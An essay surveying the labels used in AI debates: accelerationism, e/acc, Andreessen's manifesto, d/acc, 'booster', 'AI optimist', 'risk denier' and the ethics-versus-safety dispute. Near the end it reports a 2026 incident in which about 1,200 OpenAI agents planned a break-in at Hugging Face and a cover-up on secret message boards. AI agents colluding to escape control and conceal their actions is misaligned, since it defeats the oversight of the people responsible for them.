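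Noys doubted that speeding up capitalism would get anyone out of it. One of his examples was Aleksei Gastev, a Soviet poet who dreamed of merging the worker with the machine and promoted the American practice of measuring factory workers' movements to make them more efficient. Noys saw a danger that the Soviet Union would simply copy capitalism's most dehumanising management techniques under a dictatorship.

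### Land, the left and the far right

The philosopher Nick Land took the idea furthest. In the 1990s he led a group at the University of Warwick that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and dance music. Land thought of capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence that was remaking society and would eventually produce an AI that surpassed and eliminated humanity. He didn't hope for anything better after capitalism. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he refused to distinguish between destroying capitalism and intensifying it because, in his view, capitalism already overturns itself more thoroughly than any revolution could. He later joined the neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and want states run like companies.

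In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim the word for the left with a manifesto for "accelerationist politics". They thought capitalism had become too stagnant to deliver the future it once promised. They argued that the left should take over capitalism's technology and use it to automate work, instead of retreating into small local communities. Land thought their manifesto did more to revive accelerationism than to separate its left-wing form from his own.

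Srnicek and Williams adopted the word only three years after Noys used it as a criticism. They didn't quite reclaim it, because they were not among the people Noys had named. Deleuze, Guattari and the other French thinkers he named were dead by 2010. Land, whom Noys had also criticised, came closer to reclaiming it.

White supremacists gave the word a violent meaning in the late 2010s. They believe modern society is beyond saving and want to hasten its collapse through murder and sabotage so they can build a white state. Neo-Nazis had advocated this since the 1970s without calling it accelerationism. They probably picked up the word through Land, whose neoreactionary readers mixed online with the alt-right. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the word in a heading of his manifesto.

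Readers therefore can't tell from the word "accelerationist" alone what somebody wants to speed up or what they hope will follow. An investor who wants more data centres and fewer rules expects the present order to flourish, while a neo-Nazi accelerationist wants it to collapse. Both meanings are in current use. The Accelerationism Research Consortium, for example, studies violent extremists. Someone who calls a technology executive an accelerationist may also, deliberately or not, make them sound a little like an extremist.

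### How e/acc named itself

Effective accelerationism started partly as a joke. On 31 May and 1 June 2022, a few pseudonymous Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. One of them, who posted as "swarthy", published a newsletter to explain it and was already denying that it was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism.

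The name "effective accelerationism" made both mistakes easy to make. The founders modelled it on "effective altruism" as a jab at that movement, and they credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The abbreviation "e/acc" followed an existing pattern, since accelerationists on Twitter had already divided themselves into "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc", for "unconditional".

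The best-known founder, Beff Jezos, later admitted that his announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost". In December 2023, Forbes revealed against his wishes that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensic comparison of voice recordings supported the identification.

Verdon had created the account while working for a big technology company. During the Covid pandemic he and other frustrated employees began talking late at night on Twitter's audio service. The New Atlantis quotes him complaining that such companies made talented engineers hate themselves, and wishing for "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He eventually quit, sold his car and moved in with his parents. He then took out a loan to start a company and filled his home with $100,000 worth of chips.

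### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and a co-founder who posted as Bayeslord set out the theory in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They began with the work of the physicist Jeremy England on matter that has energy flowing through it. England built on a result in statistical physics that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

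P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy the process produces, roughly a measure of how far it spreads energy out beyond use, and k is a constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very hard to undo. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, may for this reason settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, and that life may have begun this way.

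Verdon and Bayeslord extended this to everything else. They argued that living things reproduce because more of them can use up more energy, and that intelligence helps them find it. They described companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and said capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. They concluded that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" by helping them grow.

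The physics doesn't support so much. The equation compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another. England's work does compare different outcomes, but their likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them, so the outcome that dissipates the most energy need not be the most likely. An outcome also isn't good just because physics favours it. For example, a fire uses up a forest's energy much faster than the living trees do, but people don't consider that a reason to start one.

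One reader of the notes made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. Critics report that e/acc's supporters sometimes answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is certain, no movement on Twitter is needed to bring it about, and decels can't do any harm.

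The founders' case against regulation is more persuasive. It relies on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, in simplified form, a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose that half of an economy grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The average growth rate starts at 2% and rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster half becomes a larger share of the economy. If the two halves grow by 0% and 4%, the average still starts at 2% but rises four times as fast. Verdon and Bayeslord concluded that rules that make everyone behave alike slow progress. They also doubted that any regulator could understand a system as complicated as an economy well enough to steer it.

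This is a good reason to let many companies try different things, as long as everyone else can survive the failures. Fisher's theorem doesn't help with the failure that doomers fear, because they think it could kill everyone.

Some of e/acc's founders also had an unusual view of what would count as a failure. They wrote that the movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and that consciousness would have to move into machines to reach the stars. They weren't worried about creating machines that were intelligent but felt nothing, because they expected conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. They offered little evidence for this prediction. If they are wrong, the civilisation that spreads through the galaxy might contain no conscious beings.

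### The badge

A supporter could join without accepting any of this, by adding "e/acc" to their name on Twitter. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both did. The label showed which side a person was on but committed them to very little. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc's supporters split about evenly between left and right. One anonymous supporter advised people to "just build", whether that meant a family, a spaceship or a better energy policy.

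Other people found the label funny. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". By September 2023, e/acc had so many imitators that another user joked about having to "name 10 e/acc forks".

The founders' jokes also worried some of their friends. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned them that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to campaign for regulation. That December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised the habit of moving fast and breaking things, which she associated with effective accelerationism, though she called it "effective acceleration".

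### Andreessen's manifesto

"Techno-optimist" is a milder name than "accelerationist" because it describes a pleasant attitude rather than a demand for speed that makes people wonder whether development could be slowed. Andreessen (2023) used it in the title of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and for the people he spoke for, but he also professed belief in accelerationism, which he defined as deliberately propelling technological development. Fortune (2023) called the text an "effective-accelerationist manifesto".

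Andreessen argued that growth is the source of everything good and that only technology can sustain it forever. In his account, markets turn inventions into lower prices, which leave people with money for other things, and their demand for those things pays for more inventions. He called this cycle the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credited to Land. Land had expected the machine to do away with humanity, but Andreessen wrote that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and looked forward to a population of 50 billion. He also insisted that people would always be the masters of their technology, a promise missing from Verdon's notes.

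"Techno-optimist" sounds milder than "accelerationist", but Andreessen was still harsh toward opponents. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down would let people die, which he called "a form of murder". He didn't account for deaths that AI itself might cause.

Andreessen also listed his enemies, which he said were "not bad people" but bad ideas, in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The list included "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on websites. Yet he also attacked a worldview as "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". He must have had some people in mind, since "unelected" describes people rather than ideas. The list also put AI safety and AI ethics on the same side,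 although the two communities often argue with each other.

"Techno-optimist" is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI. Many doomers like technology in general, and could accept most of Andreessen's account of the last three centuries while rejecting his conclusion about superintelligence. That autumn, a separate group also began calling themselves "AI optimists".

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, proposed a variant of e/acc called "d/acc" in his essay "My techno-optimism", published in late 2023. The "d" stood for "defensive", but Buterin said it could also mean "decentralized" or "differential". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, and to do so without concentrating power.

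Buterin complained that both camps' plans too often involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. A doomer might want a single authority to control all advanced AI, while an accelerationist might let a few companies race until one of them won. Buterin preferred technologies that make such a choice unnecessary. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) introduced a one-day summit in November 2024 whose topics included defence against biological threats, computer security and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

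Buterin's principle can be hard to apply because it isn't always clear which technologies are defensive. A vaccine protects people and is hard to use against anyone, but an AI that finds flaws in software is useful both to the company that wants to repair them and to a thief. A general-purpose AI can help with defense or attack, so the principle gives less guidance about the technology the two camps are mainly arguing about.

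Even so, the suffix spread to people e/acc had set out to mock. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and told listeners about "def/acc", a programme for new start-ups. Buterin was one of the donors Weiss-Blatt had listed as funding the study of existential risk. Someone with "/acc" in their profile might therefore support either side of the argument, depending on the prefix.

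### What the critics think

Molly White, who writes critically about the technology industry, thinks that e/acc and effective altruism are much the same. In *Effective obfuscation*, a Citation Needed piece written after the crisis at OpenAI, she argued that each puts a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual ambition and greed. In her view, effective altruists can justify a lucrative job at a harmful company by promising to give the money away, while accelerationists can justify almost anything that speeds up technology. She remarked that these philosophies always seemed to suit people who were getting rich. Both also assume that a very powerful AI is close, which White thought distracted people from present harms.

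White thought Andreessen was nostalgic for the time when the public revered technology founders and governments left them alone. She also mocked the physics in Verdon's notes, saying it was there to impress engineers by sounding scientific.

White's argument works better against Andreessen than against the young engineers who started e/acc. Andreessen is a billionaire who invests in technology companies, and those companies would benefit if governments followed his manifesto. Verdon was an unhappy employee when he helped start e/acc, though he later founded a company. White also acknowledged that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of what they earn, so self-interest can't explain everyone.

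Andreessen had already responded to the charge of greed in his manifesto, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions and the rest goes to society. By this reckoning, a founder who gets rich has made everyone else much richer. But 2% of an enormous sum is still a strong motive. The estimate is also an average over past inventions, and doesn't show that society will get as large a share of the value of AI or that the people AI harms will benefit.

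Other supporters defend e/acc as a change of mood more than a theory. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes it as a "cultural counterforce" to people who sow distrust of technology. He thinks hopeful science fiction helped inspire the space age, and that gloomier stories in recent decades have soured the public on progress. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes the movement's libertarian streak but says its writer is more moderate in practice.

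The founders also rejected the charge that they were reckless. Bayeslord was tired of reading that e/acc opposed work on alignment. He called "reliability engineering" valuable and said he only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". These comments make e/acc sound more moderate than its slogans do.

### From badge to description

By late 2025, accelerationism was "less and less claimed as a position in debates", according to *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025). Noys found it mainly among violent extremists and in e/acc, which he placed in "the upper levels of the corporate world". He blamed the decline partly on accelerationists' uncritical love of technology, which he thought merely reversed the left's old fear of it.

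The Paris End (2026), a newsletter, agreed that the left-wing version had died down, but said accelerationism itself had become "somewhat mainstream" because AI was progressing so quickly. The two views are compatible, because an idea can spread while its name goes out of fashion. There is little evidence about e/acc in particular, since Noys was writing about accelerationism as a whole and nobody seems to have counted how many profiles still display "e/acc".

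If supporters did drop the "e/acc" label, one reason may have been their success, since people with allies in government have less need to signal dissent. In 2023, a frustrated engineer could use the label to object to what seemed to be the prevailing gloom. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and one of them, the Zynga founder Mark Pincus, invoked effective accelerationism by name.

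Outsiders use "accelerationist" for people and organisations that never chose the label. Anton Leicht called the industry-backed campaign against Alex Bores "the accelerationists", and other writers call politically active technology investors the "Tech Right". Some people given the accelerationist label have a record that hardly fits it. The Techmeme summary that named Trump the "Decel-in-Chief" listed Elon Musk, who worked for Trump's government in 2025, among the "effective accelerationists", although Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause.

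## "Booster", "AI bro", "hype merchant" and "risk denier"

Critics use "booster" for people who exaggerate, or seem to exaggerate, what AI can do. Someone can want AI to develop quickly without doing this. Americans had long used the word for people who talked up their home towns, and the hero of Sinclair Lewis's satirical novel *Babbitt* (1922) belongs to a Boosters' Club.

### Boosters

Critics of the AI industry were using "booster" by late 2024, when the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were finishing *The AI Con* (2025), a book on AI hype. In it, they recall years of rebutting "tech boosters" on social media, and in one chapter they set out to explain "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". Their podcast making fun of hype began on 31 August 2022, according to the design magazine Eye.

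The best-known attack on boosters is *How To Argue With An AI Booster* (2025), a 16,000-word essay by Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry. Zitron complained that sceptics have to answer endless "but what about?" questions, while an "optimist" can take a speculative scenario seriously without facing such demands.

Zitron sees the typical booster as a spectator. He had noticed that people who were closer to building things with language models insisted less that he was missing out. He wrote that boosters support AI as fans support a football team, except that even Dallas Cowboys fans have "a tighter grasp on reality". In *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2025) quotes this passage with some unease. He fears that the label will spread to anyone who willingly uses a language model, or who accepts only part of the case against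 language models. People already use other insults for ordinary users. The magazine Dazed reports "botlicker" and "slopper", the latter for someone who uses ChatGPT for everything.

Carrigan uses "pathologisation" to mean treating an opinion as an illness. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, comes close to doing this in *The Booster Shot*, where she sees no point in arguing with boosters because it is "like arguing with addicts or cultists". Critics have also compared doomers to cultists.

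Exaggeration can at least be checked, and sceptics exaggerate too. Zitron had described technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, as pushing AI into everything in a desperate attempt to revive a dying business. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the accounts and found that revenue rose from $307 billion in 2023 to $403 billion in 2025 at Google's parent company, and from $228 billion to $305 billion at Microsoft. The figures don't separate out the growth that came from AI, but neither company was dying. AI also improves quickly, so a claim that made someone a booster in 2023 may be an ordinary description three years later.

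### Hype merchants and AI bros

"Hype merchant" adds the charge that someone is making money from the exaggeration. People used the term about AI well before ChatGPT. "Cast a Critical Eye Over the A.I. Hype Merchants" (Lashinsky, 2019), in the February 2019 issue of Fortune, warned companies against wasting their money. One of Lashinsky's interviewees said that a company could not buy AI and then "suddenly flip a switch".

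Having money at stake and exaggerating are separate faults. *The AI Booster Tier List*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers, grades boosters from A to F. Genuine enthusiasts get an A, however wrong they are. People who stand to gain indirectly get a C, corporate boosters get a D, and the companies that build the models get an F. The grades below B seem to depend mostly on how much a booster has to gain.

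"AI bro" is harder to date. It follows the pattern of "tech bro" and "crypto bro", and probably spread with the image generators of 2022, when artists used it for people who made pictures with the generators and told illustrators to get used to it. People use the label to accuse someone of belonging to a pushy, male technology subculture. Bender and Hanna make a similar charge without the label when they write about technology leaders who appeal to "a particular type of nerdy masculinity". They also report receiving sexist and racist abuse for criticising these leaders, so the complaint is about more than style. But the charge has no bearing on whether an AI bro is right about AI, and it doesn't distinguish the two camps very well. Demos (2026), in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, describes a 2023 video artwork that gives feminised voices to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky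 and Nick Bostrom alike.

The essayist Freddie deBoer prefers "AI Guy". In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he accuses Scott Alexander of giving up normal standards of evidence by insisting that AI is no ordinary technology. Alexander is an odd person to group with boosters, since he had put the risk of catastrophe at about a third. Zitron similarly uses AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped write, as his example of what "optimists" get away with, although AI kills nearly everyone in one of its two endings.

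### How a warning might sell the product

Many critics think that doomers are boosters, even if unintentionally. Their argument usually goes back to Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who studies the history of technology and coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts about the power of their inventions and turned those boasts into warnings. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of his 2024 essay, he still thought that progressive academics spent too much time on the latest hyped technology and too little on whatever was already hurting people.

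Bender and Hanna apply the idea to P(doom). Their book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" and got estimates of doom ranging from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse". They argue that it makes the people who build AI seem "powerful— if not godlike" to the audience and distracts from present harms. The broadcaster KQED summed up their position as the view that boosters and doomers are "flip sides of the same coin".

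Other writers have applied the argument to particular texts. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* discusses the 2023 pause letter, which asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them. The question makes sense only if such minds are within reach, and the article finds little evidence that they are. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became famous, counts talk of an apocalypse as part of the hype, along with panic about uncanny chatbots and the spectacle of a battle between technology giants.

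Jacob Coxon had evidently heard all this before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote. A week later the writer Richard Seymour answered him in Jacobin with *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour didn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, were sincere, but he thought they were still telling the world that their work was supremely important and deserved enormous investment. In his view, the danger even gave them a reason to carry on, because if conscientious people didn't build the technology, worse people would.

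Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the point about sincerity more directly in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), writing that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". An AI powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be able to do everyday tasks such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at the time, and people investing in the most valuable companies in history want to hear that no earlier technology has been as powerful.

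Philip Ball's version has more to do with vanity. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now believe it themselves. By their reasoning, if AI is the product of their special genius, it must be very dangerous. Ball was dismayed that so few reporters asked where the warnings came from.

Some critics go further and suggest that people are spreading fear of AI on purpose. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Some AI enthusiasts make the same charge. Stephen Messer, a co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], expects "the most magical stretch of history" and thinks people call AI dangerous because it makes them important. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that the same people used to predict mass unemployment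 and switched to extinction in late 2023, when the jobs failed to disappear. He warns readers that everyone telling a frightening story has something to sell, but he has a commercial interest in AI himself.

### Who gains by the warnings

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is the fullest reply. It first points to experts outside the companies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Academics may also enjoy feeling that their field matters, as Messer would point out, but most had no AI company to promote.

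Alexander next cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Hinton only after 2023, when he resigned from Google to speak more freely. He had worked there for about a decade after selling it a start-up for $44 million. He had already profited from AI before he warned against it, though the warning itself doesn't seem to have earned him anything.

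Some people have given up money or risked it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit that works on alignment, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, but this is less certain. Tenbarge cites a report that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, and technology companies usually hand over shares gradually. A short stay might limit what Coxon knew and what he lost by leaving, but it doesn't give him a motive to advertise a company he was accusing of gambling with people's lives.

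Dario Amodei, by contrast, has a lot to gain from a high opinion of AI. But Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated what to do about superintelligence. Amodei didn't yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the danger to sell Anthropic's products. The date also contradicts Messer's claim that the extinction story replaced the jobs story in 2023.

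However, a belief that predates a business can still be useful to it. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a television commercial during a World Cup quarter-final that opened with a burning house. A voice asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cut to rows of gravestones. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) interpreted it as an attempt to present Anthropic as the industry's good guys. Sam Altman posted that he had thought the ad was satire. The ad was plainly a warning, but it promoted the company's trustworthiness more than the power of its product.

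Most AI commercials avoid the subject of extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, more commercials would probably mention it. Investors might respond differently from television viewers, but the evidence is thin. Seymour (2026) notes in *The extinction pitch*, a longer version of his essay, that the warnings "haven't hurt" valuations and that Anthropic was reportedly worth $965 billion. But a company can become very valuable despite frightening people, so this doesn't show that the fear helped.

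The warnings may even hurt the industry. The labour and technology writer Brian Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, and he has often accused AI companies of "doom marketing", which he says impresses investors, customers and governments with the power of their technology. But in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he thought that the idea that AI could kill everyone might strengthen the popular movement against big technology companies.

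The resignations are good evidence against a deliberate campaign, but they don't rebut Seymour or Serazio, who accept that the warnings are sincere and object to their effect. Still, that effect doesn't make every doomer a booster. Bender and Hanna define hype as inflating something that "you, the consumer, absolutely need to buy or invest in". Yudkowsky shares the boosters' high expectations of what AI will be able to do, but he owns no AI company and wants governments to forbid the product. Asking who benefits can't settle whether those expectations are too high, because that is a question about AI.

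People who aren't worried about AI can have money at stake too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says the danger doesn't worry him. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he owns shares should, by the same reasoning, dismiss LeCun's reassurance.

### "AI optimists"

Some people who thought the risk was low chose their own label. In late 2023 the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope began writing as "AI optimists". They argued that AI is easier to control than people because researchers can inspect and adjust everything inside a model but not inside a brain. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Both worked on understanding or aligning models, and they weren't opposed to safety research.

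The name was a response to the gloom that they and their supporters saw among rationalists and effective altruists. Some members of those communities thought this was unfair, pointing out that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, had said in 2019 that AI had about a 90% chance of being safe even without extra effort. Others worried that a label would make it harder for people to change their minds, the same objection Ruby had raised to "doomer".

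"Optimist", like "pessimist", can describe a temperament as well as a forecast. People admire hopefulness, so the label makes a low estimate of the risk sound like a virtue before anyone has checked whether it is correct.

Writers also use "optimist" for different groups. An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes AI optimists as people who expect a superintelligence to bring about a utopia of abundance. Zitron used "optimist" for much the same people as "booster". Belrose and Pope made a narrower claim about control, which someone could accept without expecting utopia or overstating what present systems can do.

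### Sceptic or denier

"AI risk skeptic" is the more polite name for someone who thinks the danger is small, but it covers people with opposite reasons. Bender doubts the danger because she doesn't think these systems are intelligent. Messer thinks AI is marvellous and will stay under human control. Others expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. The shorter "AI skeptic" is even more confusing, because AI skeptics such as Zitron doubt that AI is very useful, and Messer would strongly disagree.

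"Denier" is harsher. After the extinction statement of May 2023, some people who feared AI looked for a counterpart to "doomer". Their suggestions included "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "deniers", as in climate change deniers. One of them objected to "deniers", arguing that scientists have an immense number of measurements showing that the planet is warming but perhaps a hundred comparable pieces of evidence about AI, so a reasonable person's prior assumptions still matter a great deal.

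Another replied that the claim was only that AI posed a risk of extinction, and that anyone who knew the standard arguments and still rejected it was being irrational. The objector agreed with the extinction statement but didn't think the evidence justified treating those who rejected it like people who deny global warming.

Expert opinion on the two subjects differs in a way that supports him. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet, but only a little over half of the researchers in the survey Alexander cites put the risk from AI at 10% or more. Those figures make it hard to say that AI poses no risk worth studying, but they don't make someone who puts it at 1% a denier. Climate deniers also dispute something that has already happened, whereas the extinction debate is about a forecast.

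By 2026, "risk denier" could also describe someone who denied events that had already happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation on 14 September, begins with a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the attack on Hugging Face that July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents planned the break-in and a cover-up on secret message boards they had set up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

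Seymour's essay appeared in Jacobin, another magazine of the American left, two days later. He accepted that the attack had happened but denied that anything had gone rogue, because OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions and equipped them for hacking, and "the models did what they were instructed to do". His argument explains the break-in better than the cover-up. Still, he was disputing what the incident meant, and a label borrowed from climate politics makes this sound like a refusal to look at the evidence.

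## "AI ethicist", "AI safety" and "TESCREAL"

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He said in a talk that November that only months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation movements in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) finds the comparison exaggerated, but closer to the truth than one might wish.

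Aaronson's mistake was reasonable. Both communities study what AI may do to society, and both criticise the companies that build it. But they disagree about which of them may use the word "safety", and each calls the other by names it did not choose.

### Who counts as an AI ethicist

"AI ethicist" can be a job title. Companies, universities and governments hire people to look for bias, invasions of privacy and similar problems in AI systems. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The pause letter later cited that paper. The title describes a person's work and doesn't imply any view about extinction. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says he has long aspired to work in both AI ethics and AI safety, but that he is more drawn to safety and his ethics work has mostly been teaching and serving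 on committees.

"AI ethicist" is also the name of a camp. In Häggström's essay, the "AI ethicists" are mainly people who work on present harms and want others to stop talking about extinction. His examples include Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist he debated in October 2023. Nick Bostrom, an academic philosopher who has written about ethics for decades, is never counted in this camp.

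Calling someone an "AI ethicist" can also be a way of dismissing them. Ozy Brennan uses the term for Gebru in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, while Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) calls her a "computer scientist". Brennan doesn't seem to mean any insult, but in an argument about what AI can do, "ethicist" may make a technical expert sound like someone who judges machines without knowing how they work. Gebru left "ethics" out of the name of her organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute.

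Emily Bender, whom others often place in the same camp, has objected to the story of two camps more than to the label. In 2023 she published a reply to journalists called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split in a group that was once united, and most of these researchers were never part of such a group.

### The dispute over "safety"

Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the decade before ChatGPT, only a small group of people used the term "AI safety", and they meant catastrophic and largely theoretical risks. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. Governments and companies then adopted the term, bringing money and official attention.

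Researchers on the ethics side objected to the narrow meaning of "safety". In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to an image of the thief. If "safety" covers only extinction, an institute set up to make AI safe could ignore both that error and a program that rejects job applicants because of their race. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in the journal Science in 2023 that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes a similar request from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which wanted the government's definition to be "expansive" and listed discriminatory hiring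 software among the harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had the opposite complaint, telling Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AIs to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. He said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work to prevent it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Mike Solana, the newsletter writer who had blamed a "decel cult" for Altman's firing, also thought the confusion was deliberate and said it benefited "people obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity programmes.

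Ordinary motives are enough to explain the broader usage of "safety". Someone who thinks that biased software endangers people can honestly call it unsafe. The word is also useful in argument, since people expect governments to ban unsafe products but are less sure what governments should do about unfair ones.

Nelson denied that anybody had broadened the term. She told Albergotti that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had worked on safe algorithms first, and had always defined safety broadly. She said the British government had tried to narrow the definition when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Her history and Yudkowsky's could both be right, because they describe different people. The rationalists used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, while a trust and safety team at a social network meant preventing fraud and abuse.

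Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to be precise: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Albergotti reported a fear that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". At the time, the American AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

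### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, think both sides have stretched the word. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that harm-related concepts tend to expand in two directions. "Bullying" used to mean deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. The term expanded horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act. Jonathan Haidt, who later helped popularise "safetyism", wrote one of the early responses to Haslam.

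Fearnley and Habli take the original meaning of "safety" to be the one used in safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars and power stations. There, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and engineers assess it for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI, "safety" has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. It has also crept vertically, from death and trauma to everyday wellbeing, as when researchers test whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or dependent.

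If Fearnley and Habli are right, Yudkowsky's meaning is no more original than Nelson's. But it is odd to count extinction as a new kind of harm, since engineers have always tried to stop machines from killing people, and extinction would be the same harm on a far larger scale. Fearnley and Habli have a better case with other outcomes called existential, such as humanity surviving but no longer deciding anything for itself. Their case is clearest for injustice, because a bank can unfairly refuse someone a loan without injuring them or damaging their property.

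They don't say whether the creep is good or bad overall. They see one benefit in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began writing these more than sixty years ago. When "safe" can mean several things, a developer has to spell out which harms the argument covers and for whom.

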